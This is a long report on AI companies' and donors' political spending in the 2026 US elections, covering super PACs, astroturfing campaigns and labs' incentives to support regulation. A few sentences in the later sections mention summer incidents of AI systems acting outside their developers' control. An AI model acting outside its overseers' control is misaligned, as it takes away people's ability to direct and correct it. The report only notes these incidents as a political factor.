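The two donors' positions diverged in spring 2026, when OpenAI endorsed Illinois's SB 315. The American Innovators Network, another group that Andreessen Horowitz backs, opposed both SB 315 and New York's RAISE Act. Build American AI endorsed SB 315 shortly after OpenAI did, once the bill had passed. Leading the Future endorsed the RAISE Act, although it had spent millions opposing the bill's sponsor, Alex Bores. At least in public, Build American AI and Leading the Future had moved towards OpenAI and away from their largest donor, Andreessen Horowitz.

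That is some evidence of OpenAI's influence, but there's a simpler explanation. A group gives up almost nothing by endorsing a law that has already passed, and polls showed that voters wanted more safeguards. The network also kept funding candidates who opposed strict rules. If OpenAI had been choosing the candidates, its change of policy should have affected the spending as well as the press releases.

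OpenAI probably gained at first from being associated with Leading the Future. Dave Kasten, a Washington policy strategist quoted in Obsolete, wrote that congressional offices routinely say "OpenAI wants" and then describe what the group wants. A legislator who believed that would have had reason to be careful with OpenAI's lobbyists. Once OpenAI started asking for stricter laws, the confusion hurt it, because offices still credited it with a position it had dropped. Shantanu Jain, a technical researcher at the company, welcomed the June statement partly because employees could show it to congressional staff.

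OpenAI issued the statement more than nine months after Leading the Future launched. It says in bold type that "No outside political group speaks for OpenAI", and that advocacy groups should avoid astroturfing. But it doesn't accuse Leading the Future of astroturfing or name any advert, candidate or bill on which OpenAI and the group disagree. Lehane was only slightly more specific in interviews, saying that OpenAI wasn't "so much into the tactics". Brockman said in May that he disagreed with some of the group's spending decisions.

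### The staff protest and the second $25 million

OpenAI's employees pressed the company harder than outsiders could. At a tense meeting in May, they asked Lehane to clarify the relationship with Leading the Future, according to an employee who spoke to Transformer. On June 1, chief strategy officer Jason Kwon previewed the public statement for staff, according to internal Slack messages reported in Lovely's (2026) *How employees forced OpenAI’s president to back down* (Semafor, October 2).

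Ten days after the statement, Brockman wrote to staff on Slack that he felt "terrible" about how the group kept reflecting on the company. He and his wife had given $25 million and had "no plans to donate more at this time". The New York Times obtained the message and published its story on September 30 (Stan, 2026, *Greg Brockman backs out of a second $25m donation*). In February, Leading the Future had told the newspaper to expect another $25 million from the couple by the end of March.

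According to Lovely's headline, the employees forced Brockman's decision. Guardrails Alliance, the rival super PAC, also said that pressure from inside and outside OpenAI had changed his mind. It has an interest in that account, since seven OpenAI employees had given it more than $215,000, according to Fearn (2026), in *OpenAI Employees Are Funding a Political Fight Against Their Own President*. Brockman complained in his own message that the group had become a distraction for his colleagues, which supports the account. But the money was already late at the end of March, so the May meeting can't be the whole explanation.

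Dropping a $25 million pledge is better evidence of distance than anything in the June statement, because it cost Leading the Future a large sum. But although Brockman reassured his colleagues in June by telling them, he told no one else. For more than three months, until the end of September, the group kept the benefit of the announced pledge, because a candidate who feared it had every reason to think the second $25 million was still coming.

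Ron Conway, the investor who gave $500,000 to the network's Democratic arm, reportedly regrets his involvement too. He doesn't work for OpenAI, so his regret is a sign of the group's falling reputation but has little bearing on whom it represented.

Some critics overstate OpenAI's role when they call Leading the Future "OpenAI's super PAC". Andreessen Horowitz and its founders gave twice as much as the Brockmans, and no public evidence shows OpenAI approving an advert or choosing a candidate. But Brockman's donation was more than a personal matter, because the head of OpenAI's political operation helped to set the group up. The group's activities in 2025 are therefore fair evidence of what some of OpenAI's leaders wanted at the time. OpenAI's signed letters on particular bills are a better guide to its position since June 2026.

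### Anthropic and Public First

Anthropic gave its $40 million as a company, so it can't say the donation was made in a "personal capacity." People have instead been confused about what the money could buy.

When Anthropic announced its first $20 million for Public First Action in February 2026, it wrote that the gift would support public education about AI. It also complained that "vast resources" had gone to political organisations on the other side. It did not mention that the gift's terms barred the group from spending the money on elections. Bloomberg, the Washington Post, Transformer and many other outlets reported or assumed that Anthropic was paying for the group's election campaigns, and neither Anthropic nor Public First Action corrected them.

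The restriction became public in April, after Transformer asked Anthropic whether the gift complied with the ban on political contributions by federal contractors. Transformer's *Anthropic’s donations can’t be used to influence elections* quotes a spokesperson as saying that Anthropic had "restricted its donation from being used to influence federal elections". Public First Action's spokesperson would not say how much of the group's money could be spent on elections.

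Public First gained the most from the two months of ambiguity. It appeared able to match Leading the Future, since a fast-growing company might give it many millions more. Transformer suggests this may have attracted other donors and reassured politicians who wanted strict rules that someone would defend them. At the time, the group's three super PACs had disclosed only $3.48 million in spending, and the public record showed a single $50,000 transfer from Public First Action.

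Other donors enabled Public First Action to send its super PACs $24.3 million, so Transformer was too pessimistic when it wondered whether the group was "a paper tiger". If some of them gave because they wrongly thought Anthropic was already paying for the campaign, that mistake helped the group raise money.

Anthropic also gained from the misunderstanding, because people in Washington treated it as a company that could punish or reward candidates, even though its gift couldn't pay for adverts telling people how to vote. The misunderstanding carried a legal risk too, since it made Anthropic look like a contractor breaking campaign finance law. There's no evidence that either organisation planned it, but either could have corrected it in one sentence.

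Anthropic did better with its second gift, in July. It said in the opening paragraph of the announcement that Public First Action can't use either donation to influence any federal, state or local election. Its April explanation mentioned only federal elections, so either the original terms already covered state and local races or Anthropic later tightened them.

The promise also depends on what counts as influencing an election. Public First Action ran an advert saying that "New Jersey needs leaders like Congressman Josh Gottheimer" and asking voters to call him about AI safeguards. Many viewers would have taken the advert as praise for Gottheimer, but under tax law it isn't necessarily political activity, because it doesn't tell anyone how to vote.

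The two organisations are very close on policy. In February, Anthropic listed four priorities that the group would pursue, all of which Anthropic also supports: transparency rules, a federal framework that leaves state laws alone unless Congress passes something stronger, export controls on chips, and targeted rules on biological weapons and cyberattacks. Anthropic insisted that these policies were not for its own benefit, because they would bring it more scrutiny. That is a reasonable claim about transparency rules, but it isn't true of export controls, from which Anthropic stands to gain.

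Anthropic's February announcement describes the group's leaders as Republican and Democratic strategists working with politicians who share its priorities. In both of its announcements, Anthropic praises the group's mission and explains why it is funding the group, without including a disclaimer like OpenAI's. It's therefore fair to treat Anthropic as supporting Public First Action's policy work unless the company objects to some part of it.

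Election adverts are a separate matter, and Anthropic's executives and employees need the same scrutiny as Brockman for funding them. Dario Amodei gave $1 million to the Public First super PAC a few weeks after Anthropic disclosed that its corporate money couldn't go to campaigns. The super PAC sent its Democratic arm almost as much as it raised from April to June, according to Axios. Amodei runs Anthropic, so anyone who counts Brockman's gift as evidence about OpenAI should also count Amodei's as evidence about Anthropic.

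The amounts are very different, though. The Brockmans provided about a third of Leading the Future's money. Amodei provided less than 4% of what reached Public First's federal super PACs, and everyone at Anthropic together provided about 11%. Four of the employees gave within four days of one another in June, which suggests that someone organised a fundraising drive, but nothing public shows that the company did. The donors may believe in the cause, and like any employee with shares, they would also benefit if their employer's preferred rules became law.

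### Campaigns that hide their sponsor

A group can also influence a debate secretly, and the five tests are useless until someone discovers the sponsor. Journalists and watchdogs uncovered several such campaigns in the first half of 2026. The evidence ranges from an admission to a chain of business relationships.

The admission concerns "John Doomer", an anonymous X account that posed as an activist worried about AI. Taylor Lorenz, a journalist who covers influencers, and Tyler Johnston of the Midas Project, an AI industry watchdog, connected Build American AI to this account and to another anonymous one, "Doomers are dumb", which mocked people who worry about AI. John Doomer posted a picture of an assault rifle two weeks before an attack on Altman's property, and compared Altman to a caterpillar that murders insects. Figures associated with Leading the Future had blamed this sort of language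 for attacks on Altman.

In June, days after OpenAI condemned astroturfing, Build American AI admitted that an outside vendor was behind multiple fake accounts that the two investigators had exposed. The admission shows that a contractor for a pro-industry group invented a violent-sounding opponent, but not that anyone at the group approved the posts.

Lorenz also has first-hand evidence about paid influencers, because a marketing agency working for Build American AI offered her a deal. She reported in WIRED in May that agencies were offering fees such as $5,000 for a TikTok video presenting China's progress in AI as a threat. A staff member at one of them, SM4, told her the goal was to shift the debate subtly. The agency said it reported directly to Vlasto, which ties this campaign to Leading the Future's leadership more firmly than the fake accounts are tied to it. OpenAI told WIRED that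 it had no corporate affiliation with either group and had not funded or otherwise supported them.

The news site is a more complicated case. In April, Nathan Calvin of Encode received an email from "Michael Chen", who said he was a reporter for The Wire by Acutus and offered only a written interview. In *The reporters at this news site are AI bots*, Johnston reports finding no trace of such a person. An AI detector flagged 69% of the site's 94 articles as fully machine-written and another 28% as partly machine-written.

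The site's own code was stronger evidence than the detectors, which can be wrong. It contained a button for generating a story draft and a box of questions for an "AI interviewer". Records on the site showed that someone typically worked through the software's list of suggested corrections in 44 seconds. The site published 42 articles that the automated reviewer still marked as needing revision.

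Johnston traced the site to Leading the Future through several links. Patrick Hynes, who runs the public relations firm Novus, was one of the few people promoting the site's articles. Novus lists the consulting firm Targeted Victory as a client, and Targeted Victory's chief executive co-founded Leading the Future. Only about 15% of the articles were about AI, and many of the others suited different interest groups, including a drug industry association that Novus also lists as a client. Landymore called the links to OpenAI circumstantial, which is right on Johnston's evidence alone. Johnston also isn't neutral, since an anonymous account had already attacked him personally.

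Leading the Future's reply revealed more than his evidence did. The group said that it had not known about the site, that a vendor appeared to have "used it without our knowledge", and that it had ended the vendor's contract. So a Leading the Future contractor probably did use the site, but there is still no evidence that the group ordered the articles or that OpenAI paid for any of them.

The site attracted almost no readers and had published nothing new by August, according to Plagiarism Today's *AI-Generated News Site Tied to PR Firm* (2026). It could still have done some harm, because one article named the clients of AI safety advocate John Sherman's video firm and said the site had asked each of them whether they would keep working with him.

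Leading the Future and its nonprofit blamed vendors for both the site and the fake accounts. That may be true, and clients often know very little about what their consultants do. But a group that chooses its contractors and has tens of millions of dollars to spend can require them to disclose whom they represent.

### OpenAI and the children's safety coalition

OpenAI had a direct role in the Parents and Kids Safe AI Coalition, which sought support for child-safety rules in California. People dispute how clearly it disclosed that role. OpenAI and Common Sense Media, a children's advocacy group, had first proposed separate ballot measures. Common Sense called OpenAI's version a "cynical attempt to protect the status quo" before the two agreed on a joint measure.

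The coalition, which the San Francisco Standard described as entirely funded by OpenAI, then asked other child-safety groups for their support. Gizmodo's *Group Pushing Age Verification Requirements for AI* recounts the Standard's findings that the coalition's messages and website didn't mention OpenAI, and that several people who signed up didn't know the company was funding it. One nonprofit leader told the Standard that learning about the funding left "a very grimy feeling". OpenAI did not respond to Gizmodo.

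OpenAI's involvement was on the public record. Common Sense Media (2026) announced the joint measure with OpenAI on January 9. Later that month, OpenAI's *Statement of Members* (2026), a form filed with California, gave the committee's name as "Parents and Kids Safe AI Coalition, sponsored by OpenAI" and others. But someone running a small charity doesn't usually search campaign finance records before answering an email about protecting children, and the email was the obvious place to mention the sponsor.

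The omission mattered because the groups might have read the proposal differently if they had known who was paying for the campaign. In March, EPIC (2026), a privacy organisation, joined a coalition that asked OpenAI to withdraw the measure, arguing that it was too narrow and limited families' ability to sue. OpenAI called it the strongest youth AI safety measure in the country. A charity could reasonably agree with either view, but it needed to know that the company facing the lawsuits was funding the campaign.

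### Accusations against the other side

People who want stricter rules face similar accusations. Dossier's *Astroturf and EA Dollars* alleges that Humans First, a group that campaigns against AI and is supposed to look bipartisan, was created by effective altruists, whose philanthropic movement has funded much work on AI risk. The article also reports that the conservative broadcasters Steve Bannon and Glenn Beck signed the group's founding document. They signed under their own names, so their support isn't fake. The accusation would be justified if the organisers had concealed who paid for the group or what it was for. Dossier's description of the group as a "censorship vehicle" doesn't establish that, but grant records or internal messages could.

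The Daily Wire similarly alleges that Democratic operatives are steering a group called "Say NO to Data Centers". But it also describes this as part of an "openly stated effort" to win votes, which is inconsistent with the suggestion that the effort is hidden. Several wealthy technology investors have gone further, suggesting that China pays local opponents of data centres. WNYC's *The theory taking the rich by storm* reports that this theory has spread despite a lack of evidence. Opposing data centres is also a different cause from supporting safety rules for frontier models, although industry figures sometimes treat them as one movement.

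Public First Action won't name its donors, which is a better-documented problem on the safety side. A voter who sees an advert from one of its super PACs therefore can't apply even the first of the five tests to most of the money behind it. Inventing activists or journalists would be worse, but nobody has shown that the group has done that.

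## Measuring what the election money achieved

In July 2026 both networks of AI super PACs seemed to be winning almost all their races. CNBC's *What AI companies want for the millions they’re spending on elections* (2026) found that of the 28 candidates Leading the Future had backed, 25 had won their primaries, two were still waiting for theirs, and only Jesse Jackson Jr. had lost. Public First had backed candidates in 11 races and lost one. The two networks wanted different laws, so these results can't mean that both were getting what they wanted.

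### Why win rates mislead

A group can achieve a high win rate by supporting candidates who would have won anyway, a strategy Molly White calls "back the winners". It pleases future members of Congress and makes the group look powerful. *A crypto and AI money guide to election night* (White, 2026) reports that crypto and AI super PACs spent in 105 contests whose outcome was never in doubt and in only 44 competitive ones. White counts a general election as competitive if the Cook Political Report rates it a toss-up or leaning to one party, and a primary as competitive if the polls are close.

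After the November election, a spokesman for Fairshake, the crypto super PAC that Leading the Future copied, told a newsletter that the PAC had backed the winner in 86 of 93 races. White's *How crypto and AI lost the midterms* (2026) found that Fairshake's candidates won all 74 races in which they were clear or likely favourites, but only 10 of the 18 competitive ones. About half of the $154.5 million Fairshake spent went to backing candidates who lost.

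Suppose a group gives $150,000 to each of 20 candidates in safe seats, then spends $5 million on one close race and loses. It can advertise a 95% win rate, with 20 wins in 21 races, even though $5 million of the $8 million it spent went to the race it lost.

A fairer test compares the results with forecasts from before the group spent anything. Suppose it backs eight candidates who each have a 95% chance of winning and two who each have a 50% chance. Even if its adverts do nothing, it should expect 8.6 wins (8 × 0.95 + 2 × 0.5) and would win all ten about one time in six.

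Primary and general election results also need to be counted separately. An advert is more likely to change votes in a primary, where all the candidates belong to the same party and many are little known, than in a general election, where most people vote for their usual party. A candidate who counts as a super PAC's success in a spring primary may still lose in November.

Election results also don't show any effect on people the group never targeted. If a state senator drops an AI bill because she fears $5 million in attack adverts, the group spends nothing on her, she wins re-election, and no tally of the group's wins and losses includes her race.

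Better evidence on votes would come from polls before and after the adverts, in districts that saw them and similar districts that didn't. Campaigns test their messages, but they have little reason to publish the results. To measure effects on the law, researchers could look at which bills legislators sponsored, weakened or dropped, and whether those who faced a threat behaved differently from those who didn't. Legislators' own explanations are less reliable, because they will want people to know they resisted a threat but will rarely admit giving in to one.

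### The New York primary

The most expensive test of AI election money was the Democratic primary for New York's 12th Congressional District, in Manhattan, where Alex Bores ran for the seat Jerry Nadler was giving up. The seat is safely Democratic, so the winner of the June 23 primary was almost certain to go to Congress.

Leading the Future made Bores its top target. CNBC reports that the group opposed him largely because he had pushed for a stricter RAISE Act than the one Governor Hochul signed. Leading the Future endorsed the softened law but kept attacking Bores, its sponsor. In one advert, it made the familiar complaint about a patchwork of state rules.

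Bores's vote in Congress can't have been worth $8 million to Leading the Future. In Michigan Public's *An AI proxy war could reshape Congress* (2026), White said that one junior member would probably have little effect on AI regulation in the next couple of years, so she saw the spending as a message to other candidates. Adam Kovacevich, who runs the technology trade group Chamber of Progress, thinks both sides were sending a message. In his view, Leading the Future wanted legislators to fear pushing for regulation without the industry's input, and Public First wanted them to know that it would support them if they did.

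Micah Lasher, another state legislator, won with 39% of the vote, and Bores came second. No AI company had spent heavily on Lasher, but former mayor Michael Bloomberg gave $10 million to support his campaign, according to *Anthropic and OpenAI waged a $27 million proxy war* (Rogelberg, 2026). In his victory speech, Lasher told the two big AI companies, "I won't be taking my cues from either of you".

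Lasher's nomination was hardly a win for Leading the Future. Axios' *AI money finds resistance on the campaign trail* (2026) pointed out that he had co-sponsored the RAISE Act and supports a moratorium on building data centres. By October he was calling for "aggressive federal regulation" of AI companies. The AI money in this race could affect only which supporter of the RAISE Act won the nomination. Public First's side lost, but the winner agreed with it on most of the policy. It could not say that it had elected a champion of AI regulation, which is what Kovacevich thinks it wanted.

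The published totals for the race differ by almost $6 million. *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina* (Stan, 2026) gives a figure for each network, while Sledge gives only their combined total.

| Source | For Bores | Against Bores | Total | Groups counted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rogelberg | $19 million | $8 million | $27 million | Leading the Future and all the pro-safety AI super PACs |
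| Stan | About $15 million | Over $8.1 million | About $23 million | The two main networks |
| Sledge | – | – | $21.3 million | The two main networks |

Most of the gap comes from smaller groups that supported Bores. They spent about $4 million if Stan's figure for Public First is right. If Leading the Future spent about $8.2 million, subtracting that from Sledge's total leaves about $13 million for Public First, $2 million less than Stan reports. Refunds or corrected filings may explain the remaining difference, as with the published totals for Jobs and Democracy.

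White's figures support the $27 million total. By her count, crypto and AI groups spent $105.6 million on the Manhattan primary and the Senate races in Ohio and Nebraska. About $64 million went to Ohio and $14 million to Nebraska, which leaves roughly $27 million for Manhattan.

Some of Bores's allies think the attacks helped him. Nathan Calvin of Encode told Axios that Bores was polling in single digits before Leading the Future got involved, and that the backlash brought him within a few thousand votes of winning. Bores told The Intercept that the spending "really served to elevate the issue of ...", according to Bot Mutiny's *Leading the Future, OpenAI-Linked Super PAC Network, Held Back* (2026).

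The attacks probably did make Bores better known. But his supporters also spent $19 million promoting him, more than twice what Leading the Future spent against him, and little-known candidates often rise in the polls as an election approaches. Nobody can separate the effect of the backlash from the effect of that spending. The attacks may also have cost Bores the last few thousand votes, though Rogelberg's report that Lasher was expected to win makes this less likely.

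### Texas, North Carolina and Illinois

The March primaries had looked better for Leading the Future. In Texas, its Republican arm, American Mission, spent about $372,000 showing an advert for Chris Gober, who won his party's nomination for a House seat. The advert called him a "Trump conservative" and a "MAGA warrior". It came closest to mentioning AI policy in a line about investing in Texas technology to "defeat China", according to the Texas Tribune (2026). Transformer's tracker recorded another win in the state's 8th District and a runoff in the 19th.

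Adverts like Gober's were common. News Times (2026) described the text of both networks' adverts as so generic that AI might have written it. We therefore can't infer from Gober's win whether Texans want AI regulation. At most, his win shows that a super PAC can help a Republican by telling Republican voters that he is conservative.

A candidate backed by AI groups won in North Carolina's 4th District. In the 1st District, Leading the Future spent $509,000 on Laurie Buckhout, who won the Republican primary but lost in November.

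The Illinois results need more care because many reports combined AI money with crypto money. The Associated Press found that the two industries spent nearly $20 million on the state's Democratic primaries and mostly lost (Brown, 2026, *AI and Crypto spent nearly $20 million to reshape Illinois’s Democratic primaries*). Crypto groups spent more than half of that, including $10.3 million in a failed attempt to stop Juliana Stratton from winning the Senate nomination.

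In Illinois, Leading the Future spent $1.4 million on Jackson, who lost, and over $1.1 million on Melissa Bean, who won, according to Common Dreams. Bean also had help from crypto and pro-Israel groups, so her win can't be attributed to Leading the Future alone.

### The general election

Sledge's *How AIPAC and AI Spent Their Money This Midterm Election* (The Intercept, 2026) found that the two main networks had spent $50.7 million in the primaries but only $8.5 million in the general election by late October. Contested general election races had received just 5% of the AI groups' direct spending, or about $3 million of those totals. Leading the Future kept spending in the last week, bringing its general election total to about $10 million, mostly in safe seats.

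White's tracker covers more groups, so it gives a larger total of $79 million across 68 House and Senate seats, with $50.2 million helping Democrats and $28.8 million helping Republicans. This split makes the AI groups look much more Democratic than they were, because an advert attacking one Democrat in a primary counts as helping the other Democrats. The Democratic total therefore includes all of the roughly $27 million spent on the Manhattan primary. Without that primary, it is about $23 million, less than the Republican total.

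Leading the Future spent more on the South Carolina Senate race than on any other competitive general election. Two super PACs in its network spent $4.8 million supporting the Republican, Darline Graham, according to Stan. She lost to Annie Andrews, a Democrat who called her "Data Center Darline". White's election-night count for the race was nearly $4.1 million, including the primary runoff. Stan published a day later, so late filings may explain the difference.

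The results below come from *Crypto and AI's $250 million election goes sideways* (White, 2026), which also covers several races where the AI money was small.

| Race | AI money | Result |
|---|---|---|
| South Carolina Senate | Nearly $4.1 million for Darline Graham (R), from Leading the Future's network | Lost |
| Michigan Senate | Just over $1 million for Mike Rogers (R), from Alliance for a Better Future | Lost |
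| Maine Senate | $810,000 for Susan Collins (R), from Alliance for a Better Future | Lost |
| Alabama 2nd District | $960,000 for Rhett Marques (R) in his primary, from Public First | Lost in November |
| North Carolina 1st District | $509,000 for Laurie Buckhout (R) in her primary, from Leading the Future; $612,000 against her, from Guardrails Alliance | Lost in November |
| Colorado 8th District | $600,000 against Gabe Evans (R), from Public First | Evans lost |
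| Nebraska Senate | $263,000 for Pete Ricketts (R) in his primary, from Public First | Won |

Alliance for a Better Future, a conservative AI group outside the two main networks, paid for an advert in Kansas that promoted AI and warned that left-wing politicians would regulate it for their own benefit. The Republican it supported also lost.

White also reported that the crypto and AI side had lost nine of the first twelve competitive races called, after spending $74.7 million on those nine. Most of that, about $64 million, was crypto money spent in Ohio, where Democrat Sherrod Brown won a Senate seat despite Fairshake's opposition.

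Public First called the election "a crushing blow to the AI industry’s anti-regulatory efforts", but its own record was mixed. Bloomberg reported on November 7 that ten of its 17 congressional candidates had won, and gave a figure of $63 million for the network. That can't all be federal election spending, because the AI super PACs spent $79 million in total, more than a third of it by Leading the Future. The $63 million may include issue advertising and gifts to other committees, such as the $3 million Public First gave in October to a super PAC supporting Scott Wiener, the author of California's SB 1047.

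### Why Leading the Future did badly

The Democratic wave explains most of the November losses. Democrats took at least seven Senate seats and more than two dozen House districts from Republicans, according to an Associated Press count cited in *What the 'Blue Wave' in the 2026 U.S. midterm election means* (Franzen, 2026). They won a Senate race in Kansas for the first time since 1932. *Here's how the candidates backed by AI super PACs fared* (Sataua, 2026) tallied the closest races for Fortune, and Stan summarises it as finding that most Republicans backed by either side lost. If voters had punished opposition to AI safeguards, Public First's Republicans should have done noticeably better than Leading the Future's. Marques, Public First's candidate in Alabama, lost in a district redrawn to favour his party.

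But the wave can't explain what happened before November. Leading the Future received no new donations between July and September, and two of its best-known donors, Brockman and Conway, had backed away from the group.

Voters' views of AI are part of the reason. An NBC News poll in March found that 57% thought AI's risks outweighed its benefits. But Blue Rose Research surveyed more than 6,000 people and found that although AI had risen in importance more than any other issue, it ranked only 29th out of 39. Kovacevich doubts that AI is a priority for voters. Kelsey Piper argued in *The spectacular failure of the first AI Super PAC* (2026) that Fairshake's method had worked because most people weren't paying attention to crypto, whereas Americans were starting to care intensely about AI. The survey suggests she was right that concern about AI was growing but, at least as of June, somewhat early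 in calling it intense.

Data centres gave people a more concrete reason to object. Voters rejected them in 40 of 41 local ballot measures on November 3, and TIME said anger over them had helped Democrats (Chow (2026), in *How AI Backlash Shaped the 2026 Midterms*). Rick Claypool of the watchdog Public Citizen told Sledge that the companies had underestimated "how much the public despises the data center buildout". A nickname like "Data Center Darline" works because voters have seen the buildings or the electricity bills. Its success is much weaker evidence of whether the same voters want compulsory audits of frontier models.

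*Leading the Future stumbles as pro-safety PACs gain ground* (Hashim and Irwin, 2026) gives more weight to the summer's incidents of AI systems acting outside their developers' control. Hashim and Irwin argue that Leading the Future should have foreseen the backlash, and that the incidents made some of its positions impossible to defend, especially its support for overriding state laws without an equivalent federal standard. The timing fits the drop in donations, but Leading the Future had also lost Brockman's second $25 million because of protests inside OpenAI that began before the summer.

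Being outspent is a weaker explanation. In Manhattan, the losing side spent more than twice as much as the winning side. Leading the Future also ended the election with just over $20 million unspent, so it could have spent far more in November. Sledge thinks the group pulled back because it realised how unpopular AI had become.

Several of its choices look poor even without hindsight. It made a state assemblyman nationally known, even though his main opponent had co-sponsored the same law. It tried to work with both parties while alienating donors in one of them, a mistake that Hashim and Irwin say Fairshake had already made. In the autumn it spent $200,000 supporting Representative Nathaniel Moran, a co-sponsor of the AI Kill Switch Act, although it wants light regulation.

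The group might call some of this a success. Sledge suggested that its aim in safe seats may have been "to buy themselves a few friends in Congress", since a few members can sometimes block a bill. By that standard, the 25 primary winners matter more than South Carolina, but nobody will know how much they help the group until a bill reaches them.

Leading the Future has said more in public about policy than about results. After Bores lost, its co-leader Josh Vlasto told Axios that the group would keep backing candidates who wanted a national framework "with strong and smart guardrails". He did not claim credit for the defeat, which Calvin took as a sign that the group knew it wasn't responsible. In July Vlasto denied to CNBC that the group opposed state laws, and pointed to its support for the RAISE Act. If that is its position, Lasher's victory was not a setback, but it's hard to see why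 the group spent $8 million against Bores.

Sam Altman was blunter, telling Politico in early October that AI money in politics was clearly not working. According to a Chinese summary of the interview, Huxiu's *Sam Altman专访* (2026), he said that political spending would not make people feel better about AI, that many people in the industry didn't listen, and that he no longer gave to candidates. Altman was judging the money by its effect on public opinion, only one of the things donors wanted from it. He also had a reason to distance himself from the spending, because news of Brockman's change of plan had come out only days before. Still, he spoke a month before the election, when calling the spending a failure was riskier than it would have been afterwards.

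### Effects on legislators and laws

Many politicians campaigned on holding technology companies to account, which suggests the money had not frightened them off the subject. Tech Oversight Project's *The AI Election* (2026) counted 136 federal and gubernatorial races with adverts on this theme, and cites estimates of $60 million in spending on the adverts. It found only two adverts that mentioned Big Tech between 2020 and 2024. The group campaigns against the large technology companies, and its count includes adverts on everything from data centres to Elon Musk's donations, so few of the 136 races were about frontier safety. But in North Carolina, Buckhout's opponents used an advert to attack her for having the support of Leading the Future, an AI super PAC.

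Some politicians also became bolder. Doug Fiefia, a Republican legislator in Utah, resisted White House pressure to drop an AI transparency bill, criticised AI super PAC money during his campaign for the state Senate, and won in June. He told Axios he would keep working on the issue. In Michigan, Democrat Abdul El-Sayed called in October for a ban on superintelligent AI and then won his Senate race.

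The public evidence of deterrence is thinner. Wilkins's *Democrats Warned Not to Upset Multi-Million Dollar AI Lobbyists* quotes a prediction that "in a lot of cases it is going to be easier to say nothing". That is plausible, particularly for a legislator with no strong views on AI and a difficult primary ahead. Fiefia and El-Sayed are also a biased sample, because reporters cover politicians who speak up rather than those who stay quiet. A survey of legislators who considered an AI bill and decided against it would be more useful than more interviews with candidates who went ahead.

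The campaign against Bores is unlikely to have caused the weakening of the RAISE Act, because Hochul signed the softened law in December 2025, before most of the spending against him. Leading the Future had existed since August, so its threats may have added to the pressure, but OpenAI's lobbying of the governor is a better explanation.

Leading the Future's $10 million campaign for preemption in late 2025 failed in Congress. The Senate had rejected a moratorium on state AI laws in July 2025, before either network existed, so neither could have influenced that vote.

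Leading the Future itself made the clearest changes of position. It endorsed a law it had attacked and supported a co-sponsor of the AI Kill Switch Act. Polls, incidents and OpenAI's change of policy could all have contributed, so these changes can't be attributed to Public First's spending either.

### The comparison with crypto

Leading the Future's founders had reason to think their plan would work, because it had seemed to work for Fairshake. In 2024 Fairshake spent $40 million to defeat Brown in Ohio, and when he lost, it claimed credit almost immediately. Brian Armstrong, chief executive of the crypto exchange Coinbase, said that "being anti-crypto is a good way to end your career". Fortune (2024) wrote that the country had finally had its crypto election.

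Congress then passed a law on stablecoins, which are digital tokens meant to hold a steady value, and made progress on a wider bill the large crypto firms wanted. CNBC attributes this to Fairshake's spending. The timing suggests the spending helped, but crypto also had a supporter in the White House. Brown was a Democrat in a state Trump carried by about 11 points, so he might well have lost without Fairshake.

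The 2026 race in Ohio makes that more likely. Crypto groups spent $64 million there against the same candidate, and he won. He faced a different opponent, so the comparison isn't clean, but the swing towards Democrats evidently mattered more than an extra $24 million. Grigera Naón (2026) wrote in *Crypto PACs spent $170 million on the midterms* that the losses upended what had seemed a reliable way to turn money into political power.

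White argues that much of Fairshake's influence in Congress came from legislators' fear of it, and that they now have less reason to be afraid. For two years, people believed Fairshake could end careers, but Leading the Future has never had a result like Brown's 2024 defeat to point to. It still has enough money for two more campaigns the size of the one against Bores, so a legislator who expects a close primary in 2028 has some reason to worry about it.

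## Testing whether a lab's support for regulation will last

Several labs asked for stricter rules in 2026, when voters were worried about AI and the labs' own models were causing incidents. Those conditions may not last, so a legislator who relies on a lab's support in 2027 needs some idea of whether that support will last once a rule becomes expensive. Anthropic and OpenAI both say they want industry-wide limits that they won't fully adopt alone, which a company could easily mean even though it sounds like an excuse.

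### Why a lab might want a rule it won't follow alone

In this example, two labs must each choose between slowing down to do more safety work and racing ahead. The numbers show how good each outcome is for the labs, with Lab A's result first.

| | Lab B slows | Lab B races |
|---|---|---|
| Lab A slows | 3, 3 | 0, 4 |
| Lab A races | 4, 0 | 2, 2 |

Lab A does better by racing, whether Lab B races or slows down. If B slows down, A gets a payoff of 4 by racing instead of 3, and if B races, A gets 2 instead of 0. B is in the same position, so both labs race and get 2, although both would get 3 if they both slowed down. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma. Either lab could sincerely ask for a law that makes everyone slow down while refusing to slow down by itself.

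The law would need a penalty large enough to make slowing a lab's better choice. The fine for racing would have to exceed 1 point for a lab that expects its competitor to slow, and 2 points for a lab that expects its competitor to race. If each point were worth $1 billion, the fine would have to exceed $2 billion to work in both cases, but the maximum under California's SB 53 is $1 million.

Now suppose that Lab A is ahead, and that slowing down would freeze both labs where they are.

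| | Lab B slows | Lab B races |
|---|---|---|
| Lab A slows | 5, 1 | 0, 4 |
| Lab A races | 6, 0 | 2, 2 |

Lab A still won't slow down alone, because racing gets it 6 instead of 5 if Lab B slows, and 2 instead of 0 if Lab B races. But it would much rather have both labs slow (5) than both race (2), because a freeze protects its lead. Lab B would rather have both race, because it gets 2 that way and only 1 under a freeze.

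In both cases Lab A can truthfully announce, "We would slow down if everyone had to, but we can't do it alone," so the statement doesn't show whether A wants safety work that would benefit both labs or wants to keep B in second place. Lab B's reaction is more informative, although B might oppose a good rule for selfish reasons. A freeze keeps every lab in its current position, while a common ceiling lets the others catch up with the leader. A leader that supports a ceiling close to its own level is therefore giving up a valuable lead.

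Real labs have more than two choices, and they sometimes slow down alone. OpenAI paused training and evaluation of its most capable models in 2026, at what it called a competitive cost, according to *OpenAI proposes shared safety checks before labs build more capable AI* (2026). Neither OpenAI nor Anthropic proposes to rely on such pauses. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, interprets Anthropic's filing for investors to mean that it will accept embedded evaluators on its own but will pace its development only if the whole industry does. OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II* calls for agreements among labs together with government measures that "shift incentives", as the fine does in the example.

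### What the labs' own policies say about competitors

Both companies' voluntary safety policies include a version of this bargain. Version 3.0 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy*, which took effect on February 24, 2026, separates what Anthropic will do regardless of other labs from what it recommends for the whole industry. It says of those recommendations that "we cannot commit to following them unilaterally".

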